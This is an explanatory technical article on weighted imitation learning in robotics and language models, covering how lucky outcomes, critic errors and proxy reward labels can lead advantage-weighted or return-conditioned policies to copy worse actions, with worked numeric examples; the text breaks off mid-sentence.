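# Misleading quality signals in weighted imitation: lucky outcomes, critic errors and mislabeled rewards

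## How weighted imitation decides what to copy

Imitation learning trains a computer program to act by having it copy recorded behaviour. The recordings, or demonstrations, may come from people steering a robot by remote control, from players of a video game, or from earlier versions of the program. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, the program learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation and then does the same. This requires no trial and error and no definition of success, but the program copies the demonstrator's mistakes as closely as their good actions.

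Weighted imitation is the usual way to avoid copying good and bad demonstrations equally. Each demonstration gets a score, or quality label, and the learner copies those with high scores more strongly. The score can be the total reward collected, an estimate of how good an action was, a pass from an automatic check, or a person's rating. Any of these can be wrong, and the learner then copies the wrong behaviour more strongly. It may perform worse than if it had copied everything equally.

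Demonstration data usually vary in quality. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) uses two robot tasks, placing a square nut on a rod and moving a can between bins, for which six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations. It compares a better pair of operators with a worse pair and measures how many extra demonstrations a mixed training set needs. *χ0* (2026) attributes success-rate fluctuations of 20% to 60% in robot manipulation under otherwise identical settings to data quality.

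In *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, Grigsby and Qi (2021) simulated a much harsher case, where poorer actions outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1. On a walking task scored out of 1,000, plain cloning reached 69. Copying only the actions with a positive estimated advantage reached 502, and also sampling the high-advantage actions more often raised the score to 828.

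Developers train language models this way too. They sample many answers from a model, keep those that score well or reach the correct result, and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) lists the variants of this method.

### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward. A state, s, is the situation in which the learner acts, such as camera images and joint positions for a robot or the text so far for a language model. An action, a, is what the learner does in that state. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrators also have a policy, usually called the behaviour policy, even if nobody wrote it down. If several people recorded the data, the behaviour policy is a mixture of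 their policies.

A reward is a number attached to each step, and the return R is the sum of the rewards actually collected in one trajectory, including the effects of chance. Many methods also discount later rewards, shrinking them by a constant factor per step. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to fold laundry and make espresso using a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end, and a large penalty for failure. The return of a successful run is therefore roughly minus the number of steps it took.

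Three further quantities are averages over chance:

- The value V(s) is the average return from state s onward if the usual behaviour continues.
- The action-value Q(s,a) is the average return if the learner first takes action a in state s and the usual behaviour follows.
- The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s): how much better the action is than the usual behaviour in the same state.

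When the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V and Q are probabilities of success, as Russo defines them. If the usual behaviour succeeds from some state 60% of the time, and gripping the can by its rim succeeds 70% of the time, that grip has an advantage of 0.1. Nobody observes V, Q or A directly. The data contain only one return per trajectory, which causes most of the difficulties with quality labels.

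### From copying everything to copying by weight

Behavioural cloning adjusts the policy to minimise

L = −E[ log π(a|s) ],

where E is the average over all state–action pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrators did. Weighted imitation puts a factor f in front:

L = −E[ f(s,a) · log π(a|s) ].

Weighted imitation is plain cloning when the weight f is 1 everywhere. If f is 0 for some examples and 1 for the rest, it is filtering, which means cloning only a subset of the data.

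In a single state with a few possible actions, a policy that can assign any probabilities minimises the weighted loss by giving each action its share of the total weight. If three demonstrators turn left with weight 1 each and one turns right with weight 3, the trained policy turns right half the time. Only relative weight matters, so a label that is too high on one action takes probability away from the others. In this simple setting, the learner can only shift probability among demonstrated actions.

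### The weighting rules in use

Top-percentile filtering ranks trajectories by return and clones the best X%. A smaller X keeps better trajectories but leaves less data to learn from. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tried X at 10, 25, 40 and 100. On a simulated walker with mediocre data, cloning the best 25% scored 80.9 and cloning the whole dataset scored 77.3, on a scale where 100 is an expert. They used the method only as a diagnostic, because finding the best X requires running the resulting policies.

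The rule gives equal weight to every action in a good trajectory, including blunders that the demonstrator later repaired. It also gives a high rank to a trajectory that began in an easy position, whatever the demonstrator did. *BAIL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) partly fixes both problems. It fits an upper envelope to the observed returns to estimate the best return available from each state, then keeps the quarter of state–action pairs whose returns come closest to that estimate.

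A binary filter on advantage sets f to 1 for each action whose estimated advantage is above zero and to 0 for every other action. One version of CRR, the method Wang, Novikov and colleagues presented in *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), uses this filter. It can discard much of the dataset. Grigsby and Qi found that the estimated advantage was negative for more than half the dataset in a typical task, and for 90% in some cases.

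Exponential weighting keeps every action but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. The weight is f = exp(A/T), where the constant T is the temperature. Raising the advantage by T multiplies the weight by about 2.7. At T = 0.5, an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one; at T = 0.1, it counts 148 times as much. When T is very large, all actions count almost equally, as in plain cloning. Errors in the advantage affect the weight in the same way, so overestimating the advantage by T also multiplies the weight by about 2.7.

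The formula has a derivation behind it, which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, set out for their method AWR. They look for the policy with the highest expected advantage, subject to a limit on how far it may move from the behaviour policy μ. They measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution is

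π*(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/T),

with T as the price of moving away from the data. Fitting a neural network to π* then needs no model of μ, because the recorded actions are already samples from it. The exponential is left over as the weight.

An earlier method, MARWIL, uses the same weight. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, write it as exp(βA), so their β is 1/T. On a car-racing simulator, the score rose from 2,710 at β = 0, which is plain cloning, to 9,492 at β = 1. They also proved that if the weights use the true advantage, the reweighted policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy in every state.

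Some recent robot work keeps the weights within fixed limits. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), a model predicts how much each short stretch of action advances the task. The weight rises linearly from 0 at two standard deviations below the average advance to 1 at two standard deviations above it.

The remaining rule leaves the loss unweighted and gives the policy the label as an extra input. The Decision Transformer trains on sequences of states, actions and the return still to come. At run time the user specifies a high return, and the program subtracts each reward from that target as it arrives. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, explain that this method can learn from poor data because an action that led to a mediocre return is still a good example of how to get a mediocre return. Their policies take either a return or an advantage as input.

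Amin and colleagues turn each action's estimated advantage into a text tag. Actions whose advantage clears a threshold get "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". They train on all the actions and run the robot with the positive tag. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) uses a close variant that sets the threshold so that 30% of the labels are positive.

Conditioning a policy on a quality tag uses nearly the same arithmetic as weighting. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a "good" tag is proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that it receives the tag. A policy conditioned on the tag therefore behaves as if each action had been weighted by that chance, and a wrong tag does the same kind of damage as a wrong weight. When the tag marks success, the result is the same policy that cloning on successful trajectories would give.

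### Two ways of estimating an advantage

One estimate takes the observed return R that followed an action and subtracts V(s), the value of the state under a function fitted to the returns in the data. MARWIL uses this estimate, R − V(s), and AWR does essentially the same. The method is simple and stable because R is observed directly. But R is a single sample, and it includes the effects of everything that came later. If a novice makes one excellent move and then drops the object, the excellent move is scored as bad. Grigsby and Qi reject observed returns for low-quality data because the resulting estimates are too pessimistic.

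The alternative replaces the observed return with a learned one. A critic, in this case a neural network for Q(s,a), trains on the Bellman equation, which ties the worth of an action to the worth of the state it leads to:

Q(s,a) = r + γ · E[ V(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount. The advantage is then the critic's figure for the recorded action minus its average figure for actions drawn from the policy. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, made this change to AWR and reported much faster learning. Since the critic pools many demonstrations, luck tends to average out, and a good move need not suffer for a later mistake. On the other hand, both terms are now guesses, and the training target for Q contains the critic's own earlier guesses about the next state. The comparison shifts as well: AWR measures an action against the average behaviour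 in the data, AWAC and CRR against the policy in training.

Some methods combine the two approaches. For example, Amin and colleagues add up the observed rewards for a fixed number of steps and use the fitted value for the rest.

| Method | How it decides what to copy | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Top-percentile cloning | Keeps the best X% by trajectory return | Observed return |
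| BAIL | Keeps the 25% of actions closest to the best expected return | Observed return and a fitted upper envelope |
| MARWIL | Weight exp(A/T) | Observed return minus fitted value |
| AWR | Weight exp(A/T), with a cap | Observed return, partly smoothed by the value function, minus fitted value |
| AWAC | Weight exp(A/T) | Learned critic |
| CRR | Keeps A > 0, or weight exp(A/T) | Learned critic |
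| Decision Transformer | Takes a desired return as input | Observed return |
| π*0.6 | Takes a "positive" tag as input | Observed rewards over some steps plus fitted value |

### One decision, a hundred demonstrations

A small example is enough to compare these rules. It has one state and one decision, which 100 people have each made once. Fifty took the "steady" action, which always returns 0.6. Fifty took the "gamble", which returns 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0; 15 won and 35 lost. The sample matches the true odds exactly, so any errors don't come from an unrepresentative dataset. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of choice, between a certain payoff and a random one, in the CRR paper.

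The true action-values are 0.6 for steady and 0.3 for the gamble. The demonstrators chose each action equally often, so the value of the state is 0.45, and the advantages are +0.15 for steady and −0.15 for the gamble.

| Demonstrations | Number | Observed return | Observed return minus value | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50 | 0.6 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Gamble, won | 15 | 1 | +0.55 | −0.15 |
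| Gamble, lost | 35 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.15 |

A perfect critic would produce the last column. The column before it shows what a learner gets from observed returns, which average −0.15 over all fifty gambles. In general, a policy that picks steady with probability p earns 0.3 + 0.3p, so results range from 0.3 to 0.6. Plain cloning copies the even split and earns 0.45, so a weighting rule that ends below 0.45 does worse than no weighting at all.

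### Where an error can enter

The table already shows the effect of chance. The 15 winning gambles have the highest label in the dataset, even though the gamble is the worse action and every outcome was measured correctly. Russo notes that selecting successful trajectories also selects "lucky draws" from the environment, and that a policy imitating the actions cannot recreate the luck. Some settings don't have this kind of randomness. When a language model picks a word, the word is only added to the text, and Chen and colleagues assume a deterministic environment for BAIL.

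The estimator can be wrong even when chance plays no part, because a fitted value function or critic is a neural network trained on limited data. If a critic valued the gamble at 0.7, all fifty gambles would get a better label than the steady action, including the ones that lost. Small errors matter too, because Grigsby and Qi found many advantage estimates so close to zero that randomness in the estimator determined their sign.

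Even a perfect estimate doesn't help if it estimates the wrong reward. O'Mahoney and Havoutis point out that with a success-or-failure reward and a fixed penalty per step, a robot's insecure grasp and its firm grasp can receive the same value if they occur equally far into the task. *χ0* labels advantage by progress over time and describes this as a heuristic proxy, because it assumes that a task only moves forward. That assumption fails when a demonstrator backs off to get a better grip.

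People supply some quality labels by hand. For the robot model *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), human annotators score the quality of each episode from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contain mistakes, and the policy takes these judgments as input. Whenever an operator takes over to correct the robot, Amin and colleagues tag the correction as positive, regardless of the value function's output. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also write that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality when they intervene.

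## When copying labelled successes is guaranteed to help

The harm from a wrong label depends on what a correct one would have achieved. Russo showed that with correct labels and unlimited data, even in a stochastic environment, cloning only the successful trajectories produces a policy that is never worse than the demonstrators', though it may be hardly any better.

### The success-conditioned policy

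Let π0 be the behaviour policy. Cloning only the successful trajectories trains the learner towards the success-conditioned policy,

π+(a|s) = P(action a | state s, the trajectory succeeded).

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of taking action a and then succeeding, divided by the probability of succeeding at all from s. When the only reward is 1 for success, these probabilities are π0(a|s) · Q(s,a) and V(s), so

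π+(a|s) = π0(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s).

The rim grip succeeds 70% of the time, against the usual 60%. If demonstrators use it 30% of the time, the new policy uses it with probability 0.3 × 0.7/0.6 = 0.35. The multiplier 0.7/0.6 is Q/V, which equals 1 + A/V because Q = V + A.

Many tasks have graded returns rather than success or failure. Russo gives these tasks a faithful label by rescaling the return to lie between 0 and 1 and labelling the trajectory a success with that probability, so a rescaled return of 0.6 gives a 60% chance of a success label. Weighting each trajectory by its rescaled return gives the same policy on average, so in practice nobody needs to draw the labels at random. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that return-proportional weights lead to exactly π0 · Q/V when rewards are positive.

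In the example with 100 demonstrations, the 50 steady actions have a total weight of 50 × 0.6 = 30. The 15 winning gambles have a total weight of 15, and the 35 losing ones add nothing. The steady action's share therefore rises from 1/2 to 30/45 = 2/3, and the policy's value rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Each winning gamble has more weight than a steady action (1 compared with 0.6), but an action's total weight is its number of demonstrations times its average return, and the losses lower the gamble's average to 0.3.

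This cancellation depends on the weights being proportional to the return. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action always returns 1 and another returns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The sure action is better, with an average return of 1 against 0.67. But if the weight is 3 to the power of the return, the sure action has an average weight of 3 and the risky one 3.67, so the ranking reverses.

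MARWIL's guarantee for exponential weights does not have this problem because the true advantage already averages over chance outcomes. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proved the same guarantee for any non-negative weight that never decreases as the true advantage rises, including the A > 0 filter.

### Why performance cannot fall

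The proof for success conditioning is short. At a given state, the average advantage of the new policy's actions is

Σ π+ · A = Σ π0 · A + Σ π0 · A² / V.

The first sum on the right is zero, because advantages average to zero under the behaviour policy. The second is a sum of squares divided by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. So at every state, making one choice with the new policy and then following the behaviour policy is at least as good as following the behaviour policy throughout. The same argument applies to the second choice, the third and so on, so the new policy is also at least as good when it makes every choice.

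Dividing the result by V gives what Russo calls action-influence: the variance of Q across the behaviour policy's actions, divided by the square of their mean. It is large when the choice of action makes a big difference to the outcome, and zero when all the actions are equally good. Russo proved that three quantities are equal at every state:

- the relative improvement, meaning the new policy's average advantage divided by V;
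- the size of the policy change, measured by the chi-squared divergence Σ (π+ − π0)²/π0;
- the action-influence.

In the steady-or-gamble example, all three quantities equal 1/9. The improvement is 0.05 on a base of 0.45, which is a relative gain of 1/9. Each action's probability changes by 1/6, so the divergence is 2 × (1/36)/0.5 = 1/9. The two actions' advantages are plus and minus a third of the value, and a third squared is 1/9.

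The improvement compounds over several decisions in a row. Suppose a task has two stages, and at each stage demonstrators choose equally often between an action that passes 90% of the time and one that passes 30% of the time. They complete both stages 36% of the time. The action-influence is 0.25 at each stage, so cloning the successes multiplies each stage's pass rate by 1.25. This raises the completion rate from 36% to 56%, a relative gain that also happens to be 56% (1.25² − 1).

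Russo also showed that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem, which asks for the largest improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. The objective is a first-order estimate of improvement, the average advantage over the states the old policy visits. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, weighted by how often successful trajectories visit each state. The limit on this distance is the action-influence summed with the same weights, so the data determine it and it needs no tuning.

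A limit on chi-squared divergence restricts how much the probability of a rare action can increase more tightly than the same limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which underlies AWR's exponential weights. If demonstrators choose an action once in 10,000 times, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows its probability to rise to about 1%, while a Kullback–Leibler limit of 1 allows about 16%.

### Safe but slow

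Russo's example of failure is a choice between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. After success conditioning, the policy picks them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate to 0.50005. This gain of 0.00005 is 1% of the gain from always picking the better action. The label is correct and the data unlimited, but the two actions succeed almost equally often, so a success reveals little about which is better. The policy therefore barely changes, which makes the size of the policy change a useful diagnostic.

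The zero point of the return matters for the same reason. Adding 1 to every return in the steady-or-gamble example leaves the advantages unchanged but raises the average return from 0.45 to 1.45. The steady share then rises only to 55%, and the policy's value on the original scale rises to 0.466 instead of 0.50. A robot reward of −1 per step gives negative returns, which need such a shift before they can serve as proportional weights. A shift much larger than necessary loses much of the improvement that weighting could give.

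Repeating the update helps if new data can be collected from each new policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions in the original data. For a single decision, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by the ratio of the two success rates. The steady action reaches 94% after four rounds. In Russo's example, the better action needs about 110 rounds to reach 90%. For longer tasks with discounted rewards, Brun and Sun's worst-case bound on the number of rounds can be far larger. They note that the slow pace has the benefit of avoiding drastic changes in behaviour.

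### What a wrong label changes

Suppose the label marks success by some other criterion, a proxy reward. Let Ã, Ṽ and Ĩ be the advantage, value and action-influence computed from the proxy, and I the action-influence under the faithful label. Cloning the proxy's successes multiplies each action's probability by 1 + Ã/Ṽ. Russo's formula compares the true improvement at a state with what the faithful label would have given:

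improvement with proxy / improvement with faithful label = √(Ĩ/I) · Corr(A, Ã).

The square root measures how sharply the proxy separates the actions, compared with the faithful label. If it is above 1, the policy moves further than it would with the faithful label. The correlation measures how closely the proxy ranks and spaces the actions as the true advantage does, giving more weight to common actions. Only the correlation can be negative, so its sign determines whether the update helps or hurts. When it is negative, a sharper proxy makes the update more harmful.

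The steady-or-gamble example shows both effects. With only two actions, the correlation is either +1 or −1.

| Success label | √(Ĩ/I) | Correlation | Value after cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Faithful, with 20% of marks flipped at random | 0.57 | +1 | 0.48 |
| Return above 0.5 | 1.6 | +1 | 0.53 |
| Return above 0.8 | 3 | −1 | 0.30 |

A threshold of 0.5 improves on the faithful label because the steady action always passes and the gamble passes only 30% of the time. At a threshold of 0.8, only winning gambles pass, and the policy ends far below plain cloning's 0.45. Russo found the same rise and fall in a simulation with 100 actions.

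Random label flips do little harm here because they affect both actions equally. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the flips weaken the signal without reversing it. Errors that favour a bad action can do harm at a much lower rate.

With more than two actions, the correlation can fall between -1 and 1. Suppose three equally common actions have true success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the proxy swaps the rates of the two worst. The sharpness is unchanged and the correlation is 0.5, so the success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.62 if the proxy matched the true rates. A proxy that swaps the rates of the best and worst actions lowers the success rate to 0.38. The formula applies to one state at a time, so the same proxy can help in one part of a task and hurt in another.

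### Learning many outcomes at once

The guarantee covers only one definition of success. Some methods train a single policy for many goals by labelling each trajectory with the outcome it reached, then cloning it as a demonstration of how to reach that outcome. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that this can make a policy worse, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

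They split the method into two steps. The first pools the data gathered under all the goals, which replaces the separate policies with their average. The second reweights the average policy's actions by how often they led to the desired outcome. This reweighting is the safe update described above, but it starts from the average policy, which may be much worse at a goal than the policy that was already pursuing it.

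Suppose a robot throws parts into a left or a right bin, and 80% of throws land in the bin it aims for and the rest in the other. When told to fill the left bin, it aims left 95% of the time and succeeds 77% of the time. When told to fill the right bin, it aims right 95% of the time. If both commands are equally common, half of all throws aim left, and 80% of the parts that land in the left bin come from those throws. A new policy for the left bin that copies the throws that landed there therefore aims left only 80% of the time, and its success rate falls to 68%. In Eysenbach and colleagues' own two-goal example, the loss is about 13%.

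Their correction, normalisation, undoes the averaging. It trains a second policy on the pooled data without goal labels, divides the goal-conditioned policy by it, and multiplies the old policy for that goal by the ratio. In the bin example, the robot now aims left 98.7% of the time and succeeds 79% of the time. The convergence proof also requires discarding trajectories that the policies for the two goals would have produced with very different probabilities, but the experiments skipped this step.

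Normalisation gave a median improvement of only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks. The median improvement rose to 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data, and to 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the standard tasks are accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. Someone who wants only one outcome can avoid the problem by commanding only that goal when collecting data.

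These methods can also fail in environments that involve chance. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proved that they don't always converge to the best policy in a wide class of such environments. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in some settings, repeated training gets close to the best policy if the environment is close enough to deterministic.

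### Finite data and imperfect models

These theorems mostly assume exact probabilities and a policy that can take any value at any state, and neither assumption holds in real training. In Russo's two-action example, if demonstrators try each action 500 times, the worse action has more successes over a third of the time. Cloning the successes then shifts the policy toward the worse action, although this lowers the success rate only slightly because the actions are nearly equally good.

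Russo bounds the error of an imperfectly trained policy. If the policy's loss on successful trajectories exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from that of π+ by at most √(MΔ/2). M is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often π+ visits a state to how often the successful trajectories did. M can be large in a random environment, because the successful trajectories contain few of the unlucky states that the new policy will reach. In a deterministic setting, such as text generation, M is 1. Even then, the bound guarantees that some of a 0.05 gain remains only if Δ is below 0.005. For the gain of 0.00005, Δ must be below five billionths.

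A neural network also shares its parameters across states, so it may fit some states at the expense of others. With return-proportional weights, the fit favours common, high-value states, as Štrupl and colleagues point out in their analysis of reward-weighted regression. A state where demonstrators usually fail then gets little weight, even if the choice of action there matters a great deal.

Russo's analysis assumes that the behaviour policy depends only on the state. When the data come from several demonstrators, this holds only if the state includes the history of the trajectory, which carries information about who is acting. A robot policy that sees only the current camera image doesn't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover it even when every label is correct.

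## Lucky outcomes in environments with chance

When the same action can lead to different results, the highest returns in a dataset come partly from luck. A learner that selects demonstrations by high return therefore selects partly for luck, and collecting more demonstrations does not fix this. The guarantee for faithful labels doesn't apply, because a high return in one run doesn't necessarily mean a high average return.

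Chance here means that the action does not fully determine the outcome, for example because a gripper slips, a deck is shuffled or a fact is hidden from the learner. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, expect other agents to be the largest source of chance in practice. They also point out that the usual benchmarks, such as simulated walking and Atari games, are almost deterministic. Good scores on these benchmarks therefore reveal little about how well a method works when luck affects outcomes.

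### What selection removes from the data

In the steady-or-gamble dataset, only the 15 winning gambles pass a threshold of 0.8. The threshold removes the 35 losses that would show the gamble's true odds, so the gamble appears to yield 1 every time. In a dataset ten thousand times larger, 150,000 winning gambles would pass, and the gamble would still appear to win every time.

A milder filter, which keeps the best 25% of the demonstrations, can also do harm. It keeps the 15 winning gambles and 10 of the steady actions. A policy that copies this set gambles 60% of the time and earns 0.42, less than the 0.45 from copying everything.

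The probability of a whole run is the product of the demonstrator's action probabilities, π0(a|s), and the environment's response probabilities, P(s′|s,a). Selecting runs by their return changes both. The learner can copy the changed action probabilities, but at run time the environment still responds with the original P(s′|s,a).

Policies that take a desired return as input have the same weakness. With unlimited data, a policy told to achieve the return g chooses actions with probability

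π(a|s,g) = π0(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s).

The choice of action depends on how often each action produced exactly g, not on its average return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as choosing actions for the upper tail of their returns instead of the mean, which is a different optimisation problem.

Paster and colleagues built a small gambling task to show this. It has one decision and three actions, which the demonstrators choose equally often. The safe action always returns 1. One of the two gambles also returns 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5, so its other outcomes must average −6. The other gamble also loses on average and never returns exactly 1.

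Now select every run that returned 1. All the safe runs qualify, and so do half the runs of the first gamble, so the selection contains two safe choices for every gamble. A policy that copies it earns

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

This is better than copying all the data, which would earn less than −0.5. But the safe action would have earned 1 every time, as the demonstrations plainly show. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of random play, it scored −0.02 even with the best target return.

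### Which goals a policy can reach every time

Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if a policy that aims for it reaches it in every run. They consider a policy trained, with unlimited data, to predict the demonstrator's action from the history of the run and the goal that the run reached. They proved that a goal is consistently achievable under this policy exactly when

P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, goal reached).

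For a policy trained on runs that reached a goal to reach it as reliably, knowing that a run succeeded must not help predict how the environment responded along the way. The policy reproduces the actions from the successful runs, but the environment responds with its ordinary probabilities. If these match the probabilities in the selected runs, the new runs have the same distribution as the selected ones, so they also reach the goal.

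In the gambling task, a return of 1 fails this test because knowing that a gamble returned 1 reveals that it won. Any description that depends only on what the demonstrator did, such as "took the safe action", passes. In a deterministic environment, every goal passes because the action determines the outcome.

An early draft of the paper claimed that the theorem holds for policies that see only the current state. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues found a counterexample in an environment without chance, described in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022). A run consists of two choices between 0 and 1, and the goal is to make the same choice twice. In the runs that reach the goal, each choice is 0 or 1 equally often. A policy without memory that imitates these runs therefore picks at random at both steps and misses the goal half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require a policy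 with memory, but they report that policies without memory work well with their method in practice.

### Almost deterministic environments

Many real tasks involve only a little chance, so it matters how quickly the damage grows. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived a bound for policies that take a target return as input. A run has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The theorem makes three assumptions:

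- Return coverage: from every starting state, the demonstrators achieve exactly the target return with probability at least α.
- Near determinism: each action has one usual reward and next state, and something else happens with probability at most ε.
- Consistent targets: the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, as the Decision Transformer does.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most

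ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

If ε is 0 and the target is the best return achievable from each starting state, the policy is optimal. The bound weakens quickly when the environment has even a little randomness. For a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If the demonstrators reach the target only 1% of the time (α = 0.01), the bound rises to 10.2, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

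Brandfonbrener and colleagues give one-step problems in which the loss matches the bound up to a constant factor. In one of them, demonstrators choose equally often between an action that always returns 0.99 and an action that returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the second action, because the first never returns 1. It earns 0.01 on average when it could have earned 0.99. Here ε is 0.01, but the probability α of the target return is 0.005, so the ratio ε/α is 2. For a fixed α, the shortfall disappears as ε approaches 0.

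Setting the target return to 0.99 solves that problem, because the policy then takes the good action. But sometimes no target works. Suppose the good action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad action returns 1 with probability 0.01, but demonstrators choose the good action only 1% of the time. In 10,000 demonstrations, 100 use the good action and 99 of those succeed. The other 9,900 use the bad action, and 99 of those also succeed. The successes are split evenly, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks each action half the time and averages a return of 0.5. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the data, does worse.

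This failure is much milder than the previous one. Because the return is always 0 or 1, success is an accurate label, and the update raises the average return from about 0.02 to 0.5. If the new policy then collects fresh data, another update produces a policy that takes the good action 99% of the time. The loss is permanent only when the learner is limited to the original dataset.

### Exponential weights on raw returns

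Weighting whole returns exponentially favours luck without any explicit target. In the steady-or-gamble example, give each demonstration the weight exp(R/T), where R is its observed return. At T = 0.2, a steady action has weight e³ ≈ 20.1. A winning gamble has weight e⁵ ≈ 148.4 and a losing one has weight 1, so the gamble's average weight is

0.3 × 148.4 + 0.7 × 1 ≈ 45.2.

The gamble therefore gets 45.2/(45.2 + 20.1), or about 69%, of the total weight. The policy's value falls to about 0.39, below that of plain cloning. If the weights used the true expected returns, 0.6 and 0.3, instead of the observed ones, the steady action would get about 82% of the weight and the value would rise to about 0.55.

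| Temperature | Steady share, observed returns | Value | Steady share, true expected returns | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.46 | 57% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.46 | 65% | 0.49 |
| 0.38 | 50% | 0.45 | 69% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.39 | 82% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.32 | 95% | 0.59 |

With observed returns, the learner switches to preferring the worse action when the temperature T falls below about 0.38, and no temperature raises the value above about 0.464. With true expected returns, the value keeps rising toward 0.6 as the temperature falls.

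Subtracting the state's value first, as MARWIL does, multiplies every weight in that state by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change. MARWIL's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes the weights use the true advantage.

The cause is the shape of the exponential, which curves upward. Jensen's inequality states that for such a function, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average:

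E[ exp(R/T) ] ≥ exp( E[R]/T ).

The two sides are equal for the steady action because its return never varies. For the gamble at T = 0.2, the left side is 45.2 and the right side is 4.5, so variability alone multiplies its weight by about ten. The gamble gets the same weight as an action that always pays 0.76.

This apparent worth is exactly m + v/(2T) when returns follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v. The second term is a bonus for variance that grows as the temperature falls. For other distributions, the formula is approximate. In the steady-or-gamble example, it gives a flip at T = 0.35, close to the true 0.38.

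A cap on the weights limits the bonus. If the learner uses exp((R − V)/T) with T = 0.2 and V = 0.45, a winning gamble has weight 15.6 without a cap. Capping all weights at 5 gives the steady action 57% of the total weight and raises the value from 0.39 to 0.47. The cap prevents big wins from outweighing the losses, but it also stops the learner from strongly favouring an action that really is much better.

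Luck does little harm when it affects all actions equally. If the environment adds the same random amount to the return whichever action the demonstrator takes, every action's average weight grows by the same factor, and their shares don't change. A threshold also keeps the right ranking in that case, because the better action is still more likely to clear it. The danger comes from actions that differ in how variable their results are. (This holds for unlimited data; in a small sample, even equal luck can favour the wrong action.)

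The same problem arises in control as inference, which treats choosing good actions as a problem of probabilistic inference. The exact version conditions on "optimality", which weights each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward. Russo explains that practical algorithms for stochastic environments instead hold the environment's dynamics fixed and optimise only the policy. This keeps the policy from being chosen on the assumption of good luck.

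Some methods weight trajectories by their raw returns. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) multiplies an exponential weight by a factor that reduces the influence of very rare returns, then trains return-conditioned policies on the reweighted data. On simulated locomotion, the full method, which has a second component for some policies, improved a small-network policy by 18% and the Decision Transformer by 8%. These tasks involve almost no chance, so the gains don't show that the weights are safe in tasks where chance affects returns.

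### Training repeatedly on achieved outcomes

Fresh data helps when success is a faithful label for a single goal, but it may not help when one policy learns many goals by treating whatever each run achieved as that run's goal. A 2022 counterexample by Štrupl and colleagues has two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. The best policy always picks the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time.

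Start with that policy, command each goal equally often, and retrain on the outcomes. Of the runs that reached a given goal, 60% used the matching action, so the new policy picks it only 60% of the time. Its success rate is

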